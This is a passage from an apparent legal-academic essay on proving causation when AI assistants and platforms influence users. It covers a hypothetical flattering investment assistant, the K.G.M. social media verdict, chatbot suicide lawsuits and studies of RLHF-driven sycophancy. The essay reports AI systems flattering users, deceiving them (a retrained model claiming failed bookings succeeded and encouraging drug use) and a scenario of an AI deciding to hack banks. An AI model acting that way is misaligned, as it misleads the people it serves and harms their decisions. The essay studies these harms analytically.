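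### A presumption against Ana's assistant

Suppose the company releases its assistant in the EU in January 2027. The assistant, the friend and the feed all push Ana towards the fund, and she buys it. The fund collapses, and a psychiatrist diagnoses Ana with depression and attributes it to the loss. Ana sues the company for the cost of her treatment.

She shows the court her chat history and the psychiatrist's report, and the court orders the company to disclose its logs and test results. The court would have to presume a defect if the company refused, but the company complies. Its tests show that users are much more likely to buy risky funds after a flattering reply than after a neutral one. The court finds the assistant defective because it lacks the safety the public is entitled to expect. Another court might disagree, because the Directive covers safety, not how well a product does its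 job, and flattery about investments could simply be poor service.

The presumption about typical damage probably does not help Ana. According to the recitals, a court should decide what is typical mainly from similar cases, and there may be none in which flattery about a fund led to depression. So she argues that proof is excessively difficult and that a causal link is likely. She points to the company's tests, her months of hesitation, and the fact that she moved the money an hour after the reply. The court presumes that the defect caused her illness.

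The company tries to rebut the presumption. The Directive allows it to ask for evidence too, so it obtains Ana's messages to her friend and a record of what her feed showed her. Suppose this evidence proves that the friend and the feed would have been enough without the assistant. Whether that clears the company depends on the court's test for causation.

| What the company proves | Rebuts but-for causation? | Rebuts NESS causation? | Rebuts a material contribution? |
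|---|---|---|---|
| The friend and the feed would have been enough | Yes | No | Probably not |
| An assistant without the defect would have given the same reply | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ana sent the transfer before she read the reply | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Evidence about the friend and the feed is therefore a reliable defence only under the but-for test. The company would have a stronger defence if it proved that a careful assistant would have recommended the fund in the same words, perhaps because the fund looked sound at the time. That would show that the flattery added nothing. The company could test this by running Ana's messages through a model without the defect. A bank record showing that she had already sent the transfer would be an even stronger defence.

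The Directive defines eighteen terms, but not "causal link". Under the Directive, a company's liability is not reduced when a third party's act also caused the damage, so the company could not pay Ana less on the ground that her friend encouraged her. But this rule applies only once the court has decided that the defect was a cause, and it provides no test for deciding that. Courts will presumably use national tests, so the same evidence could clear the company in one country and not in another, even though the Directive is meant to harmonise the law.

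The missing definition also affects whether Ana can raise the presumption. In the earlier example where she talked to the assistant 40 times, there was a 40% chance that she would not have bought the fund without it. The Directive also puts no number on "likely". If it means more likely than not, she could not raise a presumption of but-for causation, but she could easily raise one of material contribution, because the assistant had certainly added to her confidence.

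### Who should bear the uncertainty?

In 2022 the Commission proposed going further with an AI Liability Directive, which would have adapted national liability rules to AI, but withdrew it in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, interviewed the Italian MEP Brando Benifei about the gaps this left. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialist and Green MEPs called for new liability rules in October 2026, while the centre-right argued that the AI Act was enough. The Dutch Green MEP Kim van Sparrentak compared AI to a phone charger that explodes in someone's house, for which everyone would hold the manufacturer liable.

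The comparison is a good argument for liability without fault, but it does not help much with causation. If a charger explodes, hardly anyone will suggest that the same damage would have happened without it, whereas the company in Ana's case will suggest that the harm would have happened anyway.

The better argument for presumptions is that manufacturers know more about their products than the people who use them, which the recitals give as a reason for easing the claimant's burden. Presumptions also encourage companies to keep records and hand them over, because a product is presumed defective if the company withholds evidence or the product lacks the logging that the law requires. Finally, if nobody can find out what Ana would have done, one side has to bear the consequences of not knowing, and the company could at least have tested the effects of flattery before it released the assistant.

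This argument is stronger for the assistant's reply, which the company can rerun, than for Ana's decision, which nobody can rerun. She probably knows more about her decision than the company does, so a company trying to rebut a presumption about it faces much the same problem that she did, and may have to search her private messages for evidence. A narrower presumption could cover only the step from the defect to the reply. That would fit the argument about information better, but Ana would still have to prove the harder step, from the reply to her decision.

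Critics can also object that the two EU laws together could make a company pay without anyone having demonstrated an effect. An authority could find that an assistant breaches the ban on manipulation on the basis of only a plausible causal link and a likely effect. If a court treats the ban as a mandatory safety rule, it must then presume that the assistant is defective, and it must also presume causation if the claimant's illness is typical of such a defect. The company would have to compensate her unless it could prove that its assistant had not caused her illness. British judges had a similar worry about making defendants pay merely for increasing a risk.

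The objection has less force against the ban. An authority that wants to keep a dangerous system off the market should not have to wait for proof that it has harmed someone, and experiments on groups of users are good evidence of what a system is likely to do. Compensation, however, is for a particular person's loss. If Ana would have bought the fund and fallen ill anyway, a presumption that the company cannot rebut makes it pay for something that would have happened without its product. Some people will think that fair because the flattery was one of the influences on her. If the law takes that view, it should say that being one of the influences is enough for liability, so that the company knows what it has to disprove.

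## Overdetermined influence: how courts and jurors sort out several causes

Companies accused of influencing a user for the worse usually offer another explanation. They may argue that she was already vulnerable, that other products influenced her in the same direction, or that she would have found a substitute if theirs had not existed. The causal tests treat these explanations differently, so it matters which one the evidence supports.

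### Vulnerable users, rival products and substitutes

Suppose Ana's gambling habit made her susceptible to flattery but would not have led her to the fund on its own. The habit and the assistant's flattering reply were then both necessary. The reply is therefore both a but-for cause and a NESS cause, and evidence about the habit only explains why the flattery worked so well.

If the habit was strong enough to make her buy the fund whatever anyone told her, the reply was not a but-for cause. It was a NESS cause only if it was a necessary part of some other set of influences sufficient to make her buy. For example, the reply and the friend's advice might together have persuaded even someone without the habit. The reply could still be a material contribution if it strengthened her resolve.

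A person's vulnerability may also have caused some harm before they used the product. If Ana had gambled away half her savings before she used the assistant, the company did not cause that loss, but it may have helped cause the loss of the other half.

Now suppose Ana has no such habit, but asks three companies' assistants about the fund. All three endorse it, and any two endorsements would have been enough. The tests give the same results as in the original savings case, but every influence now comes from a company she could sue. The but-for test is hardest to defend here, because each company can escape liability by pointing to what the others did wrong.

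A substitute differs from a second product because it never acted. Ana might have asked only one assistant, but if it had not existed, she would have opened a rival's app that would have flattered her just as much. As in the earlier example of the online forum, whether the assistant's reply is a but-for cause depends on the baseline. The reply is a NESS cause and a material contribution whichever baseline is used, because the rival's app did nothing.

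| The company's explanation | But-for cause? | NESS cause? | Material contribution? |
|---|---|---|---|
| She was vulnerable, but still needed the push | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless negligible |
| Her vulnerability was enough by itself | No | Only if another sufficient set needed the push | Yes, if it added more than a negligible amount |
| Several products together were more than enough | No | Yes, if some sufficient set needed the push | Yes, unless negligible |
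| A substitute would have done the same | No, compared with no product | Yes | Yes |

An English court may never reach the last column if the evidence can answer the but-for question. A rule that requires only a likely effect concerns typical users, not Ana, so these differences matter under it only if typical users share the vulnerability or have the same substitutes. If a court presumes causation, evidence of another cause helps the company most under the but-for test.

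A rival product can be both a second cause and a substitute. A teenager who spends an hour a day on Instagram and an hour on TikTok might spend two hours on TikTok if Instagram did not exist. TikTok's logs record the hour she did spend there, which is a second cause, but nobody can observe the extra hour that would have been a substitute for Instagram.

### K.G.M. v. Meta and YouTube

On 25 March 2026 a jury in Los Angeles decided a case with several of these features. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old identified in court documents as K.G.M. and called Kaley by her lawyers, began using YouTube at age 6 and Instagram at 9. Huamani and Ortutay (2026), in *Instagram and YouTube found liable in landmark social media addiction trial*, report that she told the jury she had been on social media "all day long" as a child. She argued that the platforms had addicted her and made her mental health worse.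 Her case was a bellwether, a test case that may guide the outcome of thousands of similar lawsuits.

Her lawyers blamed features of the platforms' design, including endless feeds, autoplaying videos, notifications and algorithmic recommendations. They did not blame the posts and videos themselves, because Section 230 of the federal Communications Decency Act generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. The judge told the jurors not to consider the content.

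This separation is awkward as an account of causation, since an endless feed with no content would presumably harm nobody. But a feature and the content it delivers can both be necessary for a harm, as the gambling habit and the flattery were in Ana's case. Judge Carolyn Kuhl reasoned similarly when she refused to dismiss Kaley's claims before trial. In the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Ruling on Submitted Matter* (2025), she held that a company could be liable for a feature such as infinite scroll even if the feature did its harm by keeping a user watching harmful content.

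In that ruling, Kuhl quoted an earlier decision that courts have "rejected use of a 'but-for' test", but the quotation concerns immunity under Section 230. It means that Meta could not claim immunity merely because Kaley would have had no case without other people's posts. It does not cover how a jury should decide whether Instagram was a factual cause of her harm.

### What the companies offered as other causes

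Kaley had originally sued four companies. ByteDance, which then owned TikTok, argued before trial that her mental health problems had begun before she used the app. Kuhl answered that a jury would have to decide whether TikTok had contributed to those problems or increased them. This is the right question when a harm already existed, because a product can worsen a condition it didn't start.

Snap, which owns Snapchat, pointed to the "many other documented causes" of Kaley's injuries. Kuhl let the claim continue because Kaley had used Snapchat and an expert, Dr. Bagot, had concluded that its features could cause such injuries. That is evidence of exposure and general causation, but it leaves open the possibility that Snapchat did nothing to Kaley, the same problem as with the oxygen in *Wilsher*. Kuhl, however, was deciding only whether a jury could reasonably find for Kaley.

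Snap and TikTok settled before the trial, so the jury considered only Meta and Google, which owns YouTube. The two companies mainly attributed Kaley's problems to her childhood. According to the Daily Journal's *Landmark verdict targets social media design, awards $6 million* (2026), the defence said that her mother had abused her verbally and physically, that her father had left when she was three, and that she had feared her sister would die by suicide. The defence also said that she had been exposed to domestic violence, which she denied witnessing. Meta added that none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause of her problems.

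Even if all of this was true, it did not settle whether the platforms were a cause. An unhappy home can make a child ill on its own, but it can also lead her to keep returning to Instagram. In the second case, her home life and the platform's design act together, and each may be a but-for cause of the resulting harm. Kaley's testimony suggested the second kind of case. She said that cyberbullying and other experiences online made her feel bad, but that being away from social media made her feel worse.

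YouTube relied more on how little Kaley had used some of its features. By its count, she had watched YouTube Shorts, its feed of short vertical videos, for an average of about one minute a day since the feature began in 2020. YouTube was arguing that one alleged cause was too small to matter, not that something else was the cause, and this is a natural defence under the substantial-factor standard. But the argument addressed only that feed, and Kaley had also testified before the trial that YouTube's autoplay contributed to her addiction.

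Kaley also claimed that the companies had failed to warn users. Her mother testified that if she had known about the dangers, she "would have never given K.G.M. a phone". This was direct evidence for the but-for test, and the judge thought a jury should hear it. It has the same weakness that Ana's testimony would have, because the mother was describing a decision she never faced, after she knew how things had turned out.

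### The verdict and what it decided

Kaley's lawyers had to prove that the companies' negligence was a substantial factor in causing her harm, but not that it was the only cause, or even the main one. Huamani and Ortutay describe this less accurately as not having to prove that social media caused her struggles.

After more than 40 hours of deliberation over nine days, the jurors found against both companies. They voted 10–2 on the questions about negligence and harm and 9–3 on damages and how to divide them. They awarded $3 million in compensation, with Meta to pay 70% and Google 30%. According to the Daily Journal, they also found that both companies had acted with malice and imposed another $3 million in punitive damages, split the same way.

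The jury's percentages for Meta and Google add up to 100, leaving no share for Kaley's family, so they do not measure how much of her harm came from the platforms and how much from her childhood. Meta's 70% also does not mean that Instagram caused 70% of the harm the platforms did, because a jury dividing responsibility can consider how badly each company behaved as well as what its product did.

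The sum is equally hard to interpret as a measure of causation. Two jurors told reporters that the panel had estimated what an average person might earn and considered what Kaley had gone through and what sort of job she could now hold. A strict but-for calculation would compare her actual life with the life she would have had with the same childhood but without the negligent design. If her childhood had already reduced her likely earnings, an average person's earnings are a poor guide to what she would have earned without that design.

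We also cannot tell from the verdict which version of events the jurors believed. Some may have thought that Kaley would have been well without the platforms, and others that she would have been ill anyway, but less severely. Either view would support a finding that the platforms were a substantial factor in some of her harm.

The case is an imperfect model of unintended manipulation because Kaley alleged that the companies had deliberately designed their products to encourage compulsive use. Her lawyers showed the jury internal documents about engagement, including a YouTube goal of more than a billion hours of watch time a day by the end of 2016. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, denied that Meta designs its platforms to maximise the time people spend on them. The jury's finding of malice doesn't prove that the companies wanted to harm her, since malice in California law can include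 a conscious disregard for other people's safety. But the jurors still heard a story about deliberate conduct, whereas Ana's lawyers would have to explain how training produced flattery that nobody had asked for.

### Appeals, later cases and small doses

Meta argued after the verdict that Kaley had been addicted to other people's content, not to the platforms, according to Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*. Kuhl refused a new trial on 9 June 2026, finding substantial evidence that Instagram's design features had harmed Kaley "regardless of any of the content", as Insurance Journal's *Google and Meta Denied New Trial in Youth Social Media Addiction Case* (2026) reports. Both companies filed notices of appeal in July, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). The appeals had apparently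 produced no ruling by early December.

The next plaintiff, a Florida minor known as R.K.C., dropped his claims against Meta in July, days before jury selection, and Meta paid him nothing. He had already settled with Google, TikTok and Snap. Meta had argued that he opened his accounts only about six months before he sued, and that he averaged 8.5 minutes a day on Instagram and 1.9 on Facebook. In the Daily Journal's *Experts say early social media bellwether outcomes reveal strategy, not destiny* (2026), the litigation lawyer Jessica Nall says that such limited use would not necessarily defeat causation but would make it much harder to prove, especially when the plaintiff has to blame a design feature.

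R.K.C.'s case shows how settlements can change a causal dispute. While he was suing four companies, he could argue that their products had harmed him together. Once only Meta remained, he would have had to show that a few minutes a day on its platforms had contributed to his harm by themselves, even though the influence he blamed on Meta was no smaller than before. No court tested Meta's figures or found that its platforms had not harmed him, so the dismissal is weak evidence about causation.

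Kuhl continued to allow evidence of other causes in April, when she refused to exclude events such as sexual assault from a later case, according to the Daily Journal's *Alternative cause evidence allowed in social media addiction trial* (2026). This seems right, because jurors cannot judge what a platform added if they do not know what else was happening. MLex's *Meta denied judgment against claims in California social media addiction case* (2026) reports that in August she ruled in another case that a jury could conclude that Meta's design features, and not a third party, had caused the harm.

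A second Los Angeles trial would have tested these questions in the cases of two teenagers who blamed the platforms for depression, anxiety and eating disorders. Law360's *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial* reports that Meta settled during jury selection, leaving Snap as the only defendant. Snap settled on 2 November, according to Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (2026), and the trial ended without a verdict. Kaley's case therefore remains the only one in which a Los Angeles jury has decided whether these design features caused a user's harm.

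### Raine v. OpenAI and the chatbot cases

In the lawsuits about chatbots, plaintiffs allege that the product's own words helped cause the harm. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued its maker, OpenAI, that August. They allege that the chatbot became his closest confidant, drew him away from his family and encouraged his suicidal thinking, and that OpenAI's design choices made this foreseeable.

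OpenAI denies that it caused Adam's death. In its response to the lawsuit, it said that he had suicidal thoughts long before he used ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times. A court would have to test both sides' allegations against the full conversations and his medical history.

Even if OpenAI is right that he had suicidal thoughts earlier, that shows he was vulnerable, not that he would have died when he did without the conversations. Most people who have suicidal thoughts do not die by suicide. Under the but-for test, his parents would have to show that he would probably have survived if ChatGPT had responded differently. Under the substantial-factor standard, they could also accept that the earlier thoughts were a cause and argue that ChatGPT was another.

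The referrals suggest that the same product also steered him toward help, but they are not evidence of another cause of his death. How much they mattered depends on when they came and what ChatGPT wrote next, which their number alone does not show. A helpline recommendation may have had little effect if ChatGPT then returned to the kind of conversation his parents describe. OpenAI's argument would be much stronger if ChatGPT broke off such conversations and kept urging him to talk to someone he trusted.

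For a milder equivalent in the savings case, suppose Ana's assistant praised the fund in 40 conversations and added a standard risk warning to each reply. The warnings would matter to the total influence on her, but the praise would still be a cause. The right comparison is with an assistant that gave the warnings without the praise.

In November 2025, the Social Media Victims Law Center, whose founder led the development of the design theory in Kaley's case, and another group filed seven more lawsuits against OpenAI in California. Four concerned suicides, and the others concerned severe psychological harm. The courts have since coordinated the ChatGPT cases so that one judge can deal with the questions they share. The family of Sewell Setzer, a Florida teenager, had sued the chatbot company Character.AI over his death in 2024, and they reached a settlement agreement in January 2026. *Human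 Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) uses the Raine case, which was still in litigation at the time, to introduce experiments on how people choose between causes.

### How intent and autonomy affect what people call a cause

Carro and Lagnado asked people in Britain and the United States to read a story about a user, an AI system and hacked bank accounts. In the basic version, the user tells the AI to make money, and the AI decides to do it by hacking. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much the user and the AI had each caused the losses, how much blame each deserved and how well each could have foreseen the outcome. They also rated how likely the losses would have been without each contribution, which is close to a but-for question.

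The first 50 participants gave the AI an average causal rating of 80 and the user 42. The researchers then varied how much the AI decided for itself, with more than 50 people per version. In another study of 160 people, they swapped the roles so that an AI instructed a human.

| What happens in the story | Causal rating of the human | Causal rating of the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The human orders the hacking and the AI carries it out | 82 | 62 |
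| The human asks for money and the AI decides to hack | 51 | 80 |
| The AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 48 | 78 |
| The AI orders the hacking and the human carries it out | 83 | 57 |
| The AI asks for money and the human decides to hack | 92 | Under 30 |

When either a human or an AI ordered the hacking and the other carried it out, participants rated the human as more causal in both roles. They rated a human who followed an AI's order about 20 points higher than an AI that followed a human's. Carro and Lagnado think this may be because people see humans as freer to refuse.

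In the first row of the table, participants thought the losses would have been about equally unlikely without the human and without the AI, yet they rated the human 20 points higher as a cause. A test of necessity alone therefore does not capture what they meant by "cause". NESS would not explain the gap either, since the order and its execution were both needed.

Perceived intent is one likely explanation. When the user had asked only for money, participants gave the higher rating to whoever had decided to hack, AI or human. In the first study, about a quarter of the written explanations mentioned intent or foreseeability. Lagnado and Channon had also found earlier that people treat intended and foreseeable actions as more causal than unintended ones.

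But the experiments did not isolate intent. Whoever decided to hack also broke the law and acted last, and either could raise a causal rating. The AI's rating also hardly changed when the AI chose the goal as well as the means, although this gave it much more autonomy. A cleaner test would keep the action and its consequences the same and vary only what the actor wanted.

If people do treat intended acts as more causal, they may underestimate the effect of unintended manipulation. Suppose two companies' assistants send Ana the same flattering reply. One company wanted to sell the fund, and the other only trained its model on ratings. The two replies contributed equally to her decision, but a jury might see the first company as more of a cause. The same tendency could have helped Kaley, whose lawyers argued that Meta and Google had targeted children.

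### Adding a developer and dividing the AI

Carro and Lagnado's fourth study is more encouraging for claims about unintended harm. It added the AI's developer to the scenario. In one version, the company had found in testing that the system could attack banks but released it anyway to beat its competitors. In the other, the company had skipped the tests. Participants considered the developer highly causal in both versions, and their ratings did not differ significantly, so they did not need to believe that the company had knowingly accepted the risk.

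Introducing the developer lowered the ratings of the user, especially when the user had only asked for money, but left the ratings of the AI largely unchanged. This is useful evidence against the fear that an autonomous AI will always take the blame that belongs to its makers. However, the participants read a story that stated exactly what the developer had done wrong, which Ana might have to spend years in court to establish.

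In the last study, the researchers described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. When the user had only asked for money, the user's average causal rating fell from 51 to 25, although the user did the same thing as before. Participants did not have to divide a fixed number of points, so they could have left the user's rating unchanged.

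The NESS test has a similar problem, because describing Ana's news feed as three separate stories could make the assistant a cause. A defendant might exploit either effect. A company could describe its product as a base model, a safety filter, a memory system and a search tool to make its own part look smaller. Jurors therefore need a description that the parties have argued over, not just the first speaker's preferred one.

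None of the stories involved overdetermination in the strict sense. The user and the AI acted in a chain, and nobody else was ready to hack the banks. The AI also acted on bank accounts rather than on a person's judgement. The results show what affects ordinary causal judgements, but not how a jury would treat an assistant, a friend and a news feed that all pushed Ana towards the same fund.

### Where the AI's share of the fault goes

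In a real trial, jurors cannot order an AI system to pay. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined what happens to the blame people would otherwise give the AI. They had 199 mock jurors in the United States each judge two of four accidents involving generative AI: a fake kidnapping using a cloned voice, a dangerous weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and the deletion of business data.

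The participants first learned three tests of legal fault (lack of care, but-for causation and foreseeability). They then divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the user, the company that had deployed the AI and the AI itself. Of the 190 who passed the checks on both scenarios, 69 (36%) gave the AI some fault at least once. The AI was given some fault in 40% of judgements about the leaked manuscript, but in only 10% of those about the weight-loss plan. The weight-loss plan is the scenario most like Ana's because it involved advice that someone followed.

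Next, the researchers told the participants that an AI system is not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again without it. In 71 of the 97 judgements that had blamed the AI (73%), participants moved at least part of its share to the victim or the user rather than to the company.

This figure depends on what one thinks should have happened. Suppose a juror initially gives the victim 10%, the company 40%, the user 35% and the AI 15%. Three reasonable-looking totals and one actual juror's answer illustrate the difference:

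| Second division of fault | Victim | Company | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company takes all of the AI's share | 10% | 55% | 35% |
| Everyone's share grows in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% |
| The AI's share is split equally | 15% | 45% | 40% |
| One juror's actual answer | 25% | 30% | 45% |

The 73% figure is measured against the first row. Measured against the second, blame moved to the victim or user in only 27% of judgements. The second figure is more cautious, because a juror who merely scales up the remaining shares has not decided that the victim was more at fault. Scaling up the shares still affects how much the victim receives, because in most American states a larger share of fault for the victim means less compensation, and a user may have too little money to pay.

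Nguyen and colleagues give reasons for transferring the AI's whole share to the company, such as the rule that employers answer for their employees' wrongs. Those reasons concern who should pay, so a juror who gives some of the AI's share to a careless user has not necessarily made a causal mistake.

The last part of the experiment tested whether jurors change their findings to get the result they want. Some legal rules have a sharp threshold, so that a victim may receive nothing if she is at least 50% at fault, for example. After learning about such a rule and seeing its effect in dollars, jurors crossed the threshold in only 10 of 258 judgements. In the group that learned rules without a threshold, 3 of 131 judgements crossed the same points. One juror lowered a victim's fault from 50% to 49%, just enough to preserve the compensation, and kept essentially the same explanation. Others who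 crossed gave new factual reasons and did not mention the money.

Nguyen and colleagues propose making negligent companies and users jointly liable, so that a victim can collect from the company even if the user cannot pay. This would help when blame shifts to the user but, as they acknowledge, not when it shifts only to the victim. Ana is both the user and the victim, so joint liability would make no difference in her case unless some other person or company were also liable.

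### Should ordinary judgements decide the test?

The case for using ordinary people's causal judgements is that jurors have to apply whatever test the law adopts. Carro and Lagnado point out that legal decisions about causation often rest on common sense. If jurors cannot see why someone who helped push a bus over a cliff did not cause its fall, they may give confused or dishonest answers when a judge instructs them to apply a strict but-for test. Ordinary intuitions are also informative because people readily give high causal ratings to more than one actor, which fits the NESS and material-contribution tests better than a search for the single real cause.

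But the experiments also reveal influences on causal judgment that a causal test should exclude. Whether the company meant to manipulate Ana affects how much we should blame it, but not what the reply contributed to her decision. If jurors consider intent in deciding both causation and fault, a company that acted deliberately is penalized twice for its intent, and the victim of an accident may fail to prove causation. The number of components in the AI is an even worse guide to causation than intent.

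These findings also give no basis for choosing between the tests that matter most for overdetermined influence. Carro and Lagnado used stories in which each contribution was needed for the outcome. Nguyen and colleagues taught their jurors the but-for test at the start and then measured fault, which combines causation with care and foreseeability. Neither experiment compared jurors taught the but-for test with jurors taught a different one.

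Such research is more useful for deciding how to put a test to a jury. A court could ask jurors first whether the reply contributed to Ana's decision and then, as a separate question, whether the company was careless. It could also tell them that accepting one cause does not rule out another, and that their answer about causation should not depend on what the company intended. Experiments could check whether those instructions work, for example by describing the same three pushes towards the fund to every juror but telling only half of them that the company had wanted Ana to buy it.

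## Emergent influence: when no single decision produced it

Influence is emergent if it arises from training or interaction without anyone intending any single decision or output to produce it. This can happen in three ways. Training on user approval can teach a model to agree with people. A user and a model can shape each other over many turns of conversation. Several systems can act on one person at once without their companies coordinating. In each case, a company can say that because it never decided to flatter anyone, nobody can trace the flattery to anything it did.

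### From ratings to a habit of agreement

A chatbot begins as a base model, which has learned only to predict text. Developers then train it on examples of good answers, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. After that, many of them train it on people's preferences. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse how this last stage can increase sycophancy, the tendency to affirm what a user believes even when she is wrong:

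1. Raters compare pairs of replies. Some of them prefer a reply that agrees with the user to one that corrects her.
2. The developer fits a reward model, a program that scores replies by how much raters would like them. If the raters favoured agreement, so do the scores.
3. The developer trains the chatbot to produce replies with higher scores, while penalising it for straying too far from its earlier behaviour.

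In an idealised version of the third step, the new probability of a reply is proportional to its old probability times e^(βr), where r is the reply's score and β sets how strongly training favours high-scoring replies. Suppose the model endorsed plans like Ana's half the time before training and warned against them the other half. If training multiplies the weight of an endorsement by 1.5 and leaves the weight of a warning unchanged, the weights become 0.75 and 0.5, so the model now endorses 60% of such plans. If the probability of an endorsement had been zero before training, it would have stayed zero.

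Agreement therefore increases exactly when agreeing replies get a larger average multiplier than correcting ones. When optimization is weak, the kind of reply with the higher average score gets the larger multiplier, but under strong optimization a few agreeing replies with extremely high scores can increase agreement even if corrections score better on average.

In simulations published in 2024, Williams and Carroll took a model that its makers had already trained to be safe, had other language models play users who rated it thumbs up or down, and retrained it on those ratings over several rounds. Within a few rounds it was encouraging users to take drugs and telling them that failed bookings had gone through. When the researchers filtered harmful conversations out of the training data, the booking assistant stopped lying but learned to talk users out of booking. When only 2% of the simulated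 users were susceptible to manipulation, the model scored no worse on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity than it had before training. The study had no real users, so it is evidence of what this training can produce but doesn't show that any company's chatbot has behaved this way.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

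In a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), OpenAI said the update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial alone, but together they "may have played a part in tipping the scales on sycophancy". One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that this happened broadly.

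This is the best-known real case of emergent influence, but the causal evidence is thin. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and neither account mentions retraining the model without one of the changes. The changes may have produced the influence only in combination, or the new reward may have caused most of it.

The accounts do identify one clear decision: OpenAI chose to release the update even though some expert testers had said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Its automated tests had looked good, and the users who tried the update had liked it. The company later said that releasing it was the wrong call.

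### How much of the habit comes from ratings?

Researchers have recently questioned the usual explanation that sycophancy comes from training on ratings. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models, whose developers had published a copy from each stage of training, on three measures of sycophancy, for nine comparisons in total. After supervised fine-tuning, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they had after preference training. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

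The answer may depend on the kind of sycophancy. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) gave 13 versions of open models multiple-choice questions. Every base model already shifted its answer towards a claim in the prompt, and a professor's claim had more effect than an unreliable source's. Base models rarely dropped an answer just because a user objected, but every version with further training did so more often. Ana stated her plan before the assistant endorsed it, which looks more like deference to a claim than giving way to an objection. However, the study tested multiple-choice answers, so its findings may not apply to approving an investment.

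People's preference for agreeable replies is also weaker than usually assumed. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three collections of human comparisons. People chose the more agreeable reply more often than the less agreeable one, but by margins of only 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. These margins were often largest where agreement was appropriate, for example because the user was right.

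In the savings case, we assumed that training on ratings made the assistant agreeable. In a lawsuit about a real assistant, someone would have to prove it. The results of Yang and colleagues would make that harder, but not impossible. Their models learned from fixed pairs of replies rather than live users' ratings. And even if fine-tuning had already taught a model to agree, preference training alone might have taught it the same habit. The two stages would then be redundant causes, which comparing successive stages cannot detect.

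### What agreeable models do to people's judgement

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 participants each recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it for eight turns with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. Those who talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves about 25% more "in the right" and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger when participants only imagined being in a conflict. The study measured what people intended just after the chat, not what they did later.

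A model can also mislead people without saying anything false, by choosing examples that fit what they already believe. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, asked 557 people to work out the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6, with a chatbot supplying further sequences. The rule was that all three numbers were even, but sequences that fit a wrong guess, such as "add two each time", make that guess seem right. Of the people who used an ordinary version of GPT-5.1, 5.9% found the rule, compared with 29.5% of those who saw random even numbers. In a problem-solving study, *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), novices also gave up more of their wrong beliefs after using a less sycophantic chatbot.

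The strongest evidence on the other side comes from *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), which gave 1,500 people decisions from a set of 30, including how to divide an investment portfolio. Participants stated their initial leaning, then either decided alone, chatted with an ordinary model, or chatted with one instructed to be more sycophantic. The ordinary model offered 63% more arguments for a person's leaning than against it. Even so, people who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together after chatting with it than those who decided alone. Extra sycophancy weakened this effect but did not push people further apart than deciding alone.

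These findings are compatible because the baselines differ. Cheng and colleagues compared a sycophantic model with a less sycophantic one, and Conlon and Schwardmann also found that extra sycophancy made advice worse. But a flattering assistant can still give people useful information they would otherwise lack. A company could truthfully say that its customers make better decisions with its assistant than without one, even if the flattery misleads some of them.

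It is less clear that users reward ever more agreement. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging model, and 54.6% preferred to continue with the sycophantic one. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) found that people were less satisfied with a model instructed to put accuracy first, but no more satisfied with explicitly sycophantic versions than with the ordinary one. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic model less useful. Ratings may therefore discourage developers from making models less agreeable without encouraging them to make models much more agreeable.

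### Two changes that matter only together

Suppose a company makes two changes to its assistant. It adds a reward for thumbs-up ratings and gives the assistant a memory of earlier chats. It then measures how many users make some harmful choice. The table gives two possible sets of results.

| Changes in the assistant | If the changes need each other | If either change is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2.0% | 2.0% |
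| Reward only | 2.0% | 2.6% |
| Memory only | 2.0% | 2.6% |
| Both | 2.6% | 2.6% |

In the middle column, removing either change brings the rate back to 2.0%, so each is a but-for cause of the whole increase of 0.6 percentage points. The two attributions can add up to 1.2 points, twice the actual increase, because a but-for effect is the difference that removing something would make rather than a share of the total.

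If we want to give each change a share of the effect, we can use the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing the gains of cooperation. We add the changes one at a time, note how much each increases the effect, and average over every possible order. Whichever of the reward and memory comes first adds 0, and the other then adds 0.6. Each change gets (0 + 0.6)/2 = 0.3 points, and the shares add up to 0.6.

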